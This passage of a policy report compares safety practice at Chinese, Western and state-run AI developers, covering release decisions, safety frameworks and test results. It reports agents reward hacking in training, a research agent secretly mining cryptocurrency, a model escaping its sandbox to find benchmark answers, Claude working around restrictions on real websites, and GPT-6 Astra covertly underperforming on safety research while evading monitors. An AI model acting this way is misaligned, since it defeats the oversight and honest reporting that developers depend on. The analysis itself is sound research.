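| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so Moonshot still published a model that was far better at hacking than its last one.

The cuts look more useful in terms of marginal risk. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already an open model and solved more of the tasks than the released K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot's figures are right, the uncut version would have beaten V4.1-Flash and set a new record for open models on this test. By this standard, though, each developer can match the last release and claim to have added no risk.

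Moonshot's reasons were probably mixed. China's draft export controls, which cover malware generators and tools that discover vulnerabilities, came out about a week before the announcement. The company could hardly have filtered its data and trained two versions for comparison in a week, so it must have started earlier, perhaps because it expected the rules. It was also under pressure from the White House, which had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. The precaution did little harm to the model's ordinary coding ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. A precaution that lost Moonshot customers would be stronger evidence of its commitment.

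### Alibaba's closed and open models

Alibaba did not release the weights of its strongest Qwen 3.6 model. Webster thinks this was most likely for business reasons. Unlike the start-ups, Alibaba runs a huge cloud service, so it has the computers to serve users itself and hopes to sell them other products. Counting closed releases as careful could therefore make a commercial decision look like caution. The Strategist reports that Qwen 3.7 was also closed.

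On 19 July 2026, two days after Xi Jinping called for openness at a conference in Shanghai, Alibaba announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open. According to The Strategist, the speech was the likely reason. Alibaba also copied Moonshot by seeking a share of the revenue from other companies that run its model. Neither account attributes Alibaba's change of course to a new finding about how dangerous the models were.

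ByteDance publishes the weights of some models but keeps its main image and video generators closed. So in China, whether a developer publishes its weights is often better evidence of how it makes money than of how careful it is. If a bust moved the lead from American start-ups to Alibaba or ByteDance, the best models could still be closed but have had much less testing.

### Safety departments and safety sections

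ByteDance has created a department for AI data and safety at the same organizational level as Seed, its model laboratory, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. TechNode reports that its head is Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team formed in 2023, and its work includes finding and cleaning data, generating synthetic data, and setting quality standards for ByteDance's models.

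Even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would do most of these tasks. They can help with safety, since the people who clean the training data could remove material on pathogens or exploits, as Moonshot did with material on hacking. But TechNode mentions no dangerous-capability evaluations and gives no budget or number of staff. As with *anquan* elsewhere, "safety" in the name may refer mainly to protecting data and controlling content. The department's rank is more encouraging, because a team that reports directly to the top can more easily object to a release than one inside the laboratory that built the model.

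Many of these changes are recent. The September and October issues of *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) cover Z.ai's staged release, ByteDance's department, DeepSeek's work on cheating agents and Moonshot's cuts. Concordia AI's annual report, *State of AI Safety in China* (2026), came out in mid-July, before Z.ai's delay, and the evidence behind the AI Safety Index is older still. Both predate these changes, so they serve as a baseline. Chinese practice may have improved since then, but four developments at four companies do not yet amount to a common standard.

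Developers still disclosed little safety testing at release in the first half of the year. DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is more than 50 pages long and has separate sections on Chinese writing, web search, white-collar tasks and coding agents, but none on safety. This omission is consistent with the company's F grade for risk assessment.

The leading three publish system cards with their new models, so outsiders can follow a problem over time. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* draws on a review of all 13 model cards that Anthropic published between February 2023 and April 2026. The aim was to find how the company detects cheating by its models, which types it has seen, how it measures them and what it does about them. DeepSeek's V4 report has no safety section, so it could not support a similar study. But Anthropic chooses what goes into its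 cards, so a long series of them is better evidence of sustained attention to a problem than of success in solving it.

### DeepSeek and Xiaomi on agents that cheat in training

DeepSeek has published more about misbehaviour during training than one would expect from its safety grades. To train an agent, a developer gives a model a task, such as repairing a program, and lets it work in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Software scores the result, often by running tests on the program, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model scores well without doing the task properly. For example, an agent that finds the finished repair on the internet and copies it will pass every test, so training will make it more likely to copy again.

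In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company reports that its agents frequently attempt reward hacking or crash their environment by accident. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe the system DeepSeek built to contain them. It can run more than 380,000 sandboxes at once, and the authors treat the agents inside as untrustworthy. The main protections are:

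- **Separate networks.** The agents' sandboxes cannot reach the servers that train the model except through one controlled gateway.
- **Rules for each task.** A sandbox might be able to download from one software library but not from another, which makes it harder for an agent to fetch a ready-made answer.
- **Layers of isolation.** Ordinary sandboxes run inside virtual machines, so an agent that escapes the sandbox still does not control the physical computer.
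- **Analysis of misbehaviour.** Engineers study what agents did wrong and tighten their access accordingly.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote the paper, so the subject has attention at the top of the company. But the paper is mainly about running sandboxes cheaply and quickly. The untrustworthiness of agents is one of seven workload properties that shaped the design, and the stated concern is that agents will damage files, use up resources or disrupt other tasks.

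Xiaomi describes a more active search for cheating in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). In early experiments, its engineers saw that the model tended towards reward hacking. They added examples of good behaviour to its training and removed leaked solutions from the sandboxes. Then they set another agent to look for ways to cheat. This "hack agent" found many that the engineers had not seen during training and had not removed in their cleaning. They kept fixing the flaws it found until it could not cheat in any of the environments, and they continued to audit the model throughout training.

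Alibaba's Qwen team encountered the same problem with a coding model. The engineers removed the links that let agents look up future fixes to a program, but later in training, agents began trying to reconnect to GitHub and download the program's history by other means.

All this work has a commercial purpose, because a coding agent that has learned to cheat is a bad product, so developers are likely to continue it even if nobody outside asks them to. It also helps somewhat against loss of control, since an agent that goes around a restriction to raise its score is a small example of the behaviour that worries researchers. However, preventing known shortcuts does not show what the model would do if it found a new one, and these measures do not show whether it could help someone make a weapon. Chinese developers seem to take care where safety also improves the product, but there is much weaker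 evidence that they do so elsewhere.

### Incidents at five companies

Some incidents come to light because members of the public see the harm. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to sexualise photographs of real women and sometimes children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first limited the feature to paying users and later blocked such edits of real people. A tester could have found the weakness in minutes by requesting such an edit, so the failure to prevent this is strong evidence of carelessness at one of the Western followers.

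*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers on training an agent called ROME, describes an incident that would probably otherwise have stayed private. A firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers, and the researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When they compared the times of the alarms with the agent's records, they found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. The firewall caught this before any monitor built for the agent did, which reflects poorly on the original safeguards, but the researchers did investigate the incident and disclose it.

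Constantin reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped from a sandbox during a test in August and looked for the benchmark's answers online. Agents at DeepSeek and Xiaomi had tried much the same thing in training, so this behavior can persist in a finished model. Moonshot had already published K3's weights before the escape.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real outside websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The system marked it as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact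 as minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. The company gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. Astra's drop in performance was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, many of which were unsavoury, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI argues that Astra would often have been right to refuse openly. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and it did not find the exact cause.

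These last two reports count against the premise that the leading three are the careful group. Anthropic ran agents on the real internet and didn't notice for weeks what one of them had done, and OpenAI's monitors didn't do what they were built to do. A company could also avoid such trouble just because its model is less capable. But a careless company would not have run the comparison that exposed Astra, and it would have had little reason to publish the result.

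### What a short list of Chinese incidents can mean

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how often its models misbehave, what share of these cases it notices, and what share of those it makes public. Suppose one company's agents misbehave 20 times in a year, and the company notices ten cases and publishes eight. A second company's agents misbehave 60 times, but it notices only 12 cases and publishes two. The second company reports a quarter as many incidents even though its agents misbehave three times as often.

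The leading three are likely to have longer lists for other reasons too. Their models are more capable, and they use agents heavily in their own work, so there are more chances for something to go wrong. They also keep the weights of their best models private, which lets them see more misuse than DeepSeek can. California law requires them to report critical incidents, while a Chinese company may worry that regulators will suspend its service if it admits a failure.

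The lack of Chinese reports therefore cannot show that Chinese models behave well, and DeepSeek has admitted that its agents frequently try to cheat. It does not prove a cover-up either. Chinese engineers do write about misbehaviour, but usually in the middle of a long technical paper on training, where a journalist or a scorecard reviewer may not look. Chinese companies publish fewer accounts of what agents did in everyday use inside the company, or to outsiders, like those Anthropic published in October. The firms either do not collect that information or do not share it, and either would be a weakness if one of them took the lead in AI.

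The fairest comparison uses failures that outsiders can see without the company's help, and the worst of these involved images from xAI's Grok. Chinese image and companion apps may have caused similar harm with less attention from the English-language press. Even so, Grok's images are a reason to doubt that a Western developer would be the more careful successor just because it is Western.

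## Case evidence on state-run developers

No major scorecard grades state-run developers as a group. The AI Safety Index leaves them out, SaferAI scored only one, G42, and CAISI's reports on Chinese models cover only private firms. The evidence therefore comes from individual cases, which differ in country, ownership, model capability and release policy all at once.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the 12 developers that had published their own safety frameworks by December 2025. Of the developers in the table below, only G42 is on the list. Absence from it is weak evidence that a developer neglects safety, since the list also omits Shanghai AI Lab's framework, presumably because the lab wrote it as a guide for others.

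| Developer | State connection | Models | Main public safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | Chinese state backing | Intern, SafeWork-R1 | Risk framework with red lines |
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Set up with backing from Beijing's city government and the science ministry | Emu | Evaluations of models |
| China Telecom's TeleAI | State-owned phone company | TeleChat | Chinese industry pledge, which another China Telecom company signed |
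| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon | Acceptable use policy |
| G42 | Chaired by the UAE's national security adviser; investors include an Abu Dhabi state fund and Microsoft | Jais, K2 Think (with MBZUAI) | Safety framework |
| MBZUAI | Abu Dhabi's state-funded AI university | K2 Think, K2 Horizon | Safety scores for K2 Think |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund | ALLaM | No framework on METR's list |
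| Swiss AI Initiative | Swiss public universities | Apertus | Documentation of training data and methods |
| Sberbank | Russian state holds just over half the shares | GigaChat | No framework on METR's list |

G42 is a borderline case because it has large private investors. But it fits better with the state-run developers than with the Western followers, since a senior member of the government chairs its board.

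### Three developers in China

Shanghai AI Lab has done more public work on extreme risks than any other state-backed developer in the table. This work includes a framework, tests of other developers' models, and a group of projects called SafeWork, which Concordia AI describes. In one project, the lab trained a model, SafeWork-R1, with rewards for safe behaviour, and it claims that the model learned to reason about safety for itself. In another, researchers look for ways to prove mathematically that code written by AI agents is correct. The lab left its own models out of both its risk reports, so it has published better evidence about its competitors' safeguards than about its own.

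BAAI also both builds and evaluates models, and it has worked with Singapore on red-teaming. The United States, however, has put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations that Washington considers a national security concern. The listing makes cooperation with American testers harder, but it doesn't show that BAAI's models are unsafe.

China Telecom's AI unit, TeleAI, is closer to an ordinary commercial developer. In 2024 the company announced that it had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips, which served the government's aim of self-sufficiency. Its sister company signed the same industry pledge as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so in this case state ownership has not led to a visibly stricter promise than private firms made.

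### An association whose members build and assess models

Several of China's state-backed institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT among CnAISDA's members. The association debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit.

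The main job of the China AI Safety and Development Association in June 2025 was to represent China abroad. It had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, while its British counterpart had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Its website was only in English. Its name also changed with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

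Some of the people behind the association are clearly worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that advanced AI would eliminate humanity "if we don't do anything". At its launch, the association proposed early warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. In July 2025 it ran the Shanghai conference's first plenary session on safety, where an official of China's economic planning agency confirmed that the association had government support. Singer and colleagues nevertheless think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

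The association also has a conflict of interest, because Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI build models as well as assess them. If Beijing asked the members whether a new model was too dangerous to release, they might have an interest in clearing a member's model or holding back a direct competitor's. UK AISI has no models of its own to protect. The three leading Western developers also judge their own models, but they let outside bodies test some of them.

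So far the conflict has done little visible damage. Shanghai AI Lab published results that were embarrassing for Chinese developers, and CAICT, which does much of the official testing, does not compete at the frontier. But the members' evaluations range from tests for content that might harm China's image to tests of whether a model gives advice on dangerous chemicals, and Singer and colleagues found that their quality was sometimes unclear. The conflict would matter much more if a member took the lead in AI, because the country's best testers might then include its main developer.

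### G42's safety framework

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, published its safety framework in February 2025, meeting the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul. The framework sets two capability thresholds, one for biological weapons and one for cyberattacks. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory experience to develop a biological weapon, or could help design a new one with far greater potential for harm. G42 may later add thresholds for autonomous operation and advanced manipulation.

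Two scales of four levels then determine the response:

- **Deployment.** Level 1 requires basic safeguards. Level 2 adds real-time monitoring and filters on users' requests, and level 3 adds red-teaming and a phased release. Level 4 is for the highest stakes.
- **Security.** Level 1 is for models that pose no significant security risk, which G42 may publish. Level 2 limits access to the weights, and level 3 requires encryption and approval from several people. Level 4 requires the strongest protection available.

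METR looks for nine elements in each framework, including thresholds, protection of weights, and conditions for stopping development. G42's framework has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. xAI's has six and lacks conditions for stopping development. However, METR records only whether each element is present, and both METR and SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42's two thresholds cover fewer risks than Google DeepMind's, which include manipulation and models that resist human control.

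G42's framework will matter only if the company follows it. The oversight board, as first announced, consisted of four G42 employees, including the general counsel. G42 also promised annual outside reviews and a public transparency report. If the reviewers are independent and can publish their findings, the reviews and report would be better evidence of careful practice than the framework.

### K2 Think's launch and its known weaknesses

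The framework's first public test came seven months later with K2 Think, a reasoning model with published weights. G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) launched it in September 2025, according to MBZUAI (2025). The university's Institute of Foundation Models built K2 Think by further training Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 model, so a state-run developer started from a private Chinese company's work. K2 Think is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

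Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) report the institute's own safety tests in *K2-Think*. They tested the model on 100 cases from each of 23 public benchmarks and gave it a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest.

| What they tested | Average score | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing high-risk requests | 0.83 | Physical dangers, 0.49 |
| Staying safe throughout a conversation | 0.89 | Manipulative dialogue, 0.73 |
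| Cybersecurity and data protection | 0.56 | Keeping the system's instructions secret, 0.35 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.72 | Hidden triggers, 0.37 |

K2 Think's overall score of 0.75 is the average of the four areas, which hides some poor results. The model scored only 0.47 on refusing to help with cyberattacks. That test had 100 cases, so the true figure could be about ten points higher or lower, but the safeguard was unreliable either way. The institute acknowledged these weaknesses and said it was working on them.

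SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Adversa, a security company, had bypassed K2 Think's safeguards by exploiting the model's openness about its own reasoning. The institute promotes openness as one of its main selling points. In this case, openness helped outsiders study the model but also weakened the protection of users.

The institute tested K2 Think, found serious gaps, published the numbers and still released the weights. Its disclosure was better than DeepSeek's for V4 or Z.ai's for GLM-5.2. Releasing the weights despite those gaps was poor practice in limiting harm, but the harm was probably small because the model has only 32 billion parameters, was strongest at mathematics, and was built on a base model that anyone could already download.

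The published tests also include no dangerous-capability evaluation. If G42's framework applied to the joint launch, it allowed publishing the weights only if the model posed no significant security risk. The model probably met that condition, but the tests do not show it. Under the framework's timetable, G42 had just begun the phase in which it would expand red-teaming and monitoring.

### A stronger model from the same university

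The institute later ran a larger set of safety tests on its next model, K2, which gave the desired response in 86% of about 14,700 cases. It refused nearly all the harmful requests about biology and chemistry, but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks and refused many harmless questions that sounded dangerous. As with K2 Think, the institute published the bad results along with the good ones.

In September 2026 the institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that the largest model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 30 points above its predecessor. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored 47 in December, but the two scores may not be directly comparable because Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time.

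K2 Horizon appears slightly weaker than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the institute's own figures. *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM's model card for a compressed version, reports results for both models on 17 benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 is ahead on 14 of them. A state-run developer has therefore published the weights of a model not far below the level at which CAISI and UK AISI thought Chinese models needed testing.

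The card gives results for coding, science and office work, but none for safety. MBZUAI (2026) also announced the models without mentioning safety tests. The institute had published such tests on weaker models, so it may well have tested these too and reported the results elsewhere. Still, the omission matters more now, because K2 Horizon is much more capable than K2 Think.

The launch was also less open than the university suggested. It announced that every model came with its training data and code, but according to the model card, both would be released later. *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that the training data were still missing a day after the launch. A short delay is harmless in itself, but outsiders need the data to check whether the developer removed dangerous material before training.

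### Falcon, ALLaM and GigaChat

TII belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body (Reuters, *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source*, 2023). It has published model weights since then, including those of Falcon H1R 7B, a small reasoning model (Aletihad, *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model*, 2026).

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 prohibits four things: breaking the law, harming minors or other living beings, spreading falsehoods to hurt people, and harassment. It does not name weapons or cyberattacks, though the ban on breaking the law would usually cover them. A licence cannot stop someone who intends to commit a crime anyway. NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct* lists safety examples among the 1.2 million samples used in the model's later training, so TII did some work on refusals.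 The training data are not public. Falcon's small size probably makes it less dangerous than K2 Horizon, but TII had promised in Seoul to publish a framework whatever the size of its models.

HUMAIN and Sberbank made no such promise. HUMAIN, which Saudi Arabia launched in May 2025, develops the Arabic ALLaM models and sells computing power. Sberbank's GigaChat serves mainly Russian users. Neither company is near the frontier, and this comparison includes them mainly because of what their governments could spend. HUMAIN is the more plausible successor because Saudi Arabia could afford to buy chips and hire staff from American companies that had run out of money.

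### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed the language model Apertus with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and published the weights, training code and data documentation. They left material out of the training data if it came from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, and took steps to stop the model from reciting its training data word for word.

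These precautions protect copyright and privacy more than they prevent catastrophe. They show that a publicly funded developer can be unusually open and do without some useful data. But the universities do not depend on Apertus for revenue or national security, and they have little reason to hide anything about a model so far behind the frontier. A government that saw its laboratory as a strategic asset might not allow the same openness.

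### Less commercial pressure, or less outside scrutiny

Supporters of state ownership can argue that a lab without investors has less reason to rush. It can delay a model without going bankrupt, and its owner can order it to stop. Shanghai AI Lab's halt clause fits this argument, as does MBZUAI's publication of poor scores that a company looking for customers might have kept private.

Governments want prestige, which also creates pressure to hurry. MBZUAI announced K2 Horizon as the largest fully open release in history and as proof of the UAE's leadership in AI before it had published all the data that the claim depended on. TII had no shareholders to satisfy and still failed to publish its framework. Nearly all the developers in the table also publish the weights of some of their models, so they cannot shut those models down.

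The opposing argument is that state ownership removes outside scrutiny. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them, and journalists can investigate it, but both are harder when the owner is a government that tolerates little criticism. Employees may also be more afraid to speak up. This worry is reasonable in China, Russia and the Gulf but much less so in Switzerland, so it depends more on the kind of government than on public ownership itself. A private company in a country without a free press is also partly shielded from scrutiny.

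Abu Dhabi offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. G42 and TII are based in the same city, have ties to the same government and made the same promise in Seoul, but only G42 kept it. One likely reason is that G42 needed American chips and Microsoft's money. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, both companies gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about responsible AI. If G42's dependence on American companies explains the difference, an investment bust that weakened those companies might give G42 less reason to be careful.

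Military and political aims may also conflict with safety. A government might keep a model that is good at hacking because it wants to use it, or tell its laboratory to skip a test that would reveal the skill. G42 could plausibly face such a conflict because of its chairman's position. In China, a research centre under the industry ministry belongs to CnAISDA and also provides testing and other services to the military industry.

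Western private firms do military work too. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Meta has opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Mistral has worked with the German defence company Helsing. All six Western companies in the AI Safety Index therefore have military ties. A state-run laboratory has less freedom to refuse its owner than a private firm has to refuse a contract, although the government may punish a firm that refuses. China's content rules apply to the privately owned DeepSeek as much as to the state-owned China Telecom, so political control of chatbots is not limited to state-run developers.

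### How far the cases go

Nine developers are too few to separate the effect of ownership from those of country, size and release policy. Shanghai AI Lab and G42 have both published detailed plans for dealing with extreme risks, so not all state-run developers ignore such risks. State backing also does not guarantee care, since G42 and TII differ as much in their published safety commitments as Meta and Mistral do.

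The cases provide much less evidence about how a state-run developer would behave if it were in the lead. None of these developers has publicly reported that one of its models crossed a red line or forced it to stop, so their promises to halt remain untested. K2 Horizon comes closest to a test of present practice, and its model card is less reassuring than the safety results for the university's weaker models. Someone choosing between possible successors would learn more from knowing which laboratory it is and which outside bodies can inspect it than from knowing whether a government owns it.

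## How practice might change if followers took the lead

All the evidence so far concerns developers in their present positions, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have never had the world's most capable model. A company that tests little while it trails might test more after taking the lead, because it could no longer count on others to encounter the dangers first, or it might test less if its government wanted the new abilities quickly. Nobody can observe how a company would respond in advance, but there is evidence on some of the reasons people give for expecting a change.

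### Equal hacking skill, unequal testing

Followers can excuse doing less on safety by pointing out that a weaker model can do less harm. If that explains their behaviour, a Chinese developer whose model is about as dangerous as an earlier Anthropic model would take about as much care as Anthropic did with that model. GLM-5.2 is a test case, because AISI found it about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks and as Opus 4.5 at attacking a simulated network.

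| At release | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Published tests for severe dangers | Biology, hacking, automated AI research, sabotage | The same four | None |
| Outside testers named | UK AISI, CAISI | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, Andon Labs | None |
| Main document | System card of about 150 pages | System card of over 200 pages, then a report on sabotage | Web pages on the model's abilities |
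| Weights | Private | Private | Public |

Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.5 (2025) and its *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (2026) describe much the same procedure. The company tested versions from several points in training, including some without any safety training, and used the best score any of them reached to estimate roughly what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. Anthropic also ran trials in which people used the model to write virology protocols. Opus 4.5 helped them noticeably more than earlier models, but the protocols still contained critical errors and would not have worked. Anthropic does not seem to run such a trial for every model, since the AI Safety Index found none for the one it graded. One internal team wrote up the results and another criticised them. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" then chose the third level on the company's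 scale of protections against misuse and theft.

Z.ai's release page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, covers coding scores, architecture, download links and tools for retraining the model, but not safety tests. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that paying subscribers got GLM-5.2 on 13 June and everyone else could download it three days later.

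On the same page, Z.ai advertises that the model scored 81 on a test of coding agents, close to the 85 of Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than either model in the table. Z.ai can hardly say, then, that it thought the model was too weak to need testing, and it had good reason to check for the dangers that come with such skill. It could probably have afforded the tests, too. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at only $105 million, but investors valued the company at about $65 billion by July 2026.

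The safeguards were also unequal. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. In CAISI's earlier tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused exploit-writing tasks, so SaferAI's tasks were probably more like the latter.

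A better defence of Z.ai is that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was not new. Few people had used a model as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 when Anthropic released it, but by June anyone could pay for one. A follower might reasonably think that the leader had already done the important tests. But Anthropic's customers had to go through its safeguards, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model of its day, which would make it the strongest option for an attacker who wanted to avoid being monitored. AISI's finding that the two models matched also covers only hacking. GLM-5.2 may contain less knowledge about viruses than Opus 4.6, but Z.ai would have had to test it to find out.

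A developer that is behind can still test its models. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, when its models were much weaker than GLM-5.2, and MBZUAI published safety scores for K2 Think, which was far behind the frontier.

Still, Z.ai's decision to hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks suggests that developers take more care as their models become more capable. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, which it had not done for GLM-5.2. Pressure from Beijing may have contributed. But Z.ai began taking these precautions at a higher level of danger than Anthropic did, and only for hacking. The excuse that a developer's models are weaker therefore explains only some of the difference in practice, since practice differs even when models are equally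 capable.

### When Beijing might step in

The Chinese government might restrain the country's AI companies even if they stayed careless. Webster's reasoning is that Chinese leaders insist on both development and security, and a central rule on generative AI commits the state to giving them equal emphasis. There should therefore be some level of risk at which officials would curb the release of model weights, and Webster considers what might pose that much risk.

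He doubts that fear of dissidents would. People who want to reach a large audience online in China have to verify their identity, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. An attack on Chinese computer systems is a more likely trigger, but officials already consider those systems vulnerable to American spies and saboteurs, so it may take a lot to alarm them. An attacker also needs more than a model. Anthropic was able to find so many flaws using Mythos because it had skilled security staff and a lot of computing power, and it isn't clear that any enemy of China has both and lacks only a better model.

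Other events might change officials' minds faster. If people blamed a Chinese model for a cyber disaster, China could face recriminations like those over Covid. Even a laboratory demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might lead to new controls. Officials could then ban open releases, or allow them to continue but require developers to remove dangerous material from training data. Webster warns that officials may intervene later than outsiders hope, or in a different way.

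Since August 2026, Beijing has proposed export controls on AI, which suggests that officials are becoming less relaxed. But existing rules don't require anyone to look for dangers, and a government can't react to those that nobody has looked for.

### What remains of the warning if the leader stops

The most reassuring part of Webster's case depends on China being behind. Several Chinese experts told him that if AI turns out to be dangerous in an unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first. With Chinese models about six months behind, officials may believe they would have time to block the next releases. They could also copy whatever fix the Americans found.

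Webster does not discuss what happens if American companies stop training new models. Suppose Chinese models trail by six months and a new danger takes two months to come to light, which is how long Anthropic took to detect and report Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Beijing then has four months to act before a Chinese model has the same ability. If the American companies stopped, Chinese developers would catch up within about half a year, and Beijing would lose those four months. The next new danger would come to light two months after a Chinese release, and if the developer had published the weights, it could not take them back.

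Chinese developers would still get some warning of problems. People would go on finding faults in the American models already in use, and Chinese developers could still copy the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Google might keep training new models after its rivals had stopped. Chinese companies could also learn from each other's accidents, but they would have little time to do so, because GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out about a month apart. The best substitute for the lost warning would be for the new leader to use each model internally for several months before releasing it. The company would have to look for problems during that time and wait longer for income from the model.

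Webster's reasoning also has a more hopeful implication. If officials tolerate open releases partly because the Americans go first, they should tolerate them less if a Chinese company takes the lead. They might demand tests as soon as that happens, or only after the company's first serious accident.

### Dangers that come from the party-state

In *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) argues that the most serious risks of Chinese AI come from Communist Party rule. If he is right, those risks would remain no matter how careful developers became. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work, and a 2021 rule requires them to report software flaws to the authorities before disclosing them publicly. Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse the party. He cites an analysis of Chinese military purchasing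 in which 70% of the organisations that won AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024 were newer suppliers that did not report any state ownership.

Remler wants American officials to judge Chinese models more by what they can do and less by how far behind they are. A model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model could do it better. This is a good reason not to excuse followers because they are behind, and it supports comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 at equal capability.

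Remler argues that a Chinese model keeps its political slant and its weakness against planted instructions even when people download it and run it on their own computers, and that a ministry or large company that builds on it will find it costly to switch. He accepts the common reply that running the model this way sends no data to China and prevents anyone there from altering the answers.

Remler's case is strong as an argument about state power, and a Chinese lead would strengthen it. If the best model for finding software flaws were Chinese, Chinese intelligence would probably see many of those flaws before the people who could fix them. But his case concerns who controls AI more than how careful its developers are. A Chinese laboratory could test every model thoroughly and still have to give it to the army. American developers also work with their own armed forces, and Remler mentions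 reports that Claude helped with targeting in Iran.

Where he does discuss care, his best evidence concerns refusals. Several Chinese companies' models became much worse at refusing a set of harmful biology questions when the companies moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering:

| Developer | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 98% | 6% |
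| ByteDance | 96% | 7% |
| MiniMax | 34% | Under 1% |

Refusal rates recovered only after public benchmarks showed that they had fallen. Remler suspects that developers fix whatever outsiders measure instead of building safety into each new generation of models. This habit would be much worse in a leader than in a follower, because public benchmarks may not yet exist for abilities that no earlier model had.

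Remler also relies on CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack, but a month after his report came out, CAISI published results showing that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better. Both companies operate under party rule, so it can't be the main cause of a weakness that only one of them has. Remler writes that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks, but he also reports that newer models from Alibaba and Moonshot refuse most harmful questions about biology.

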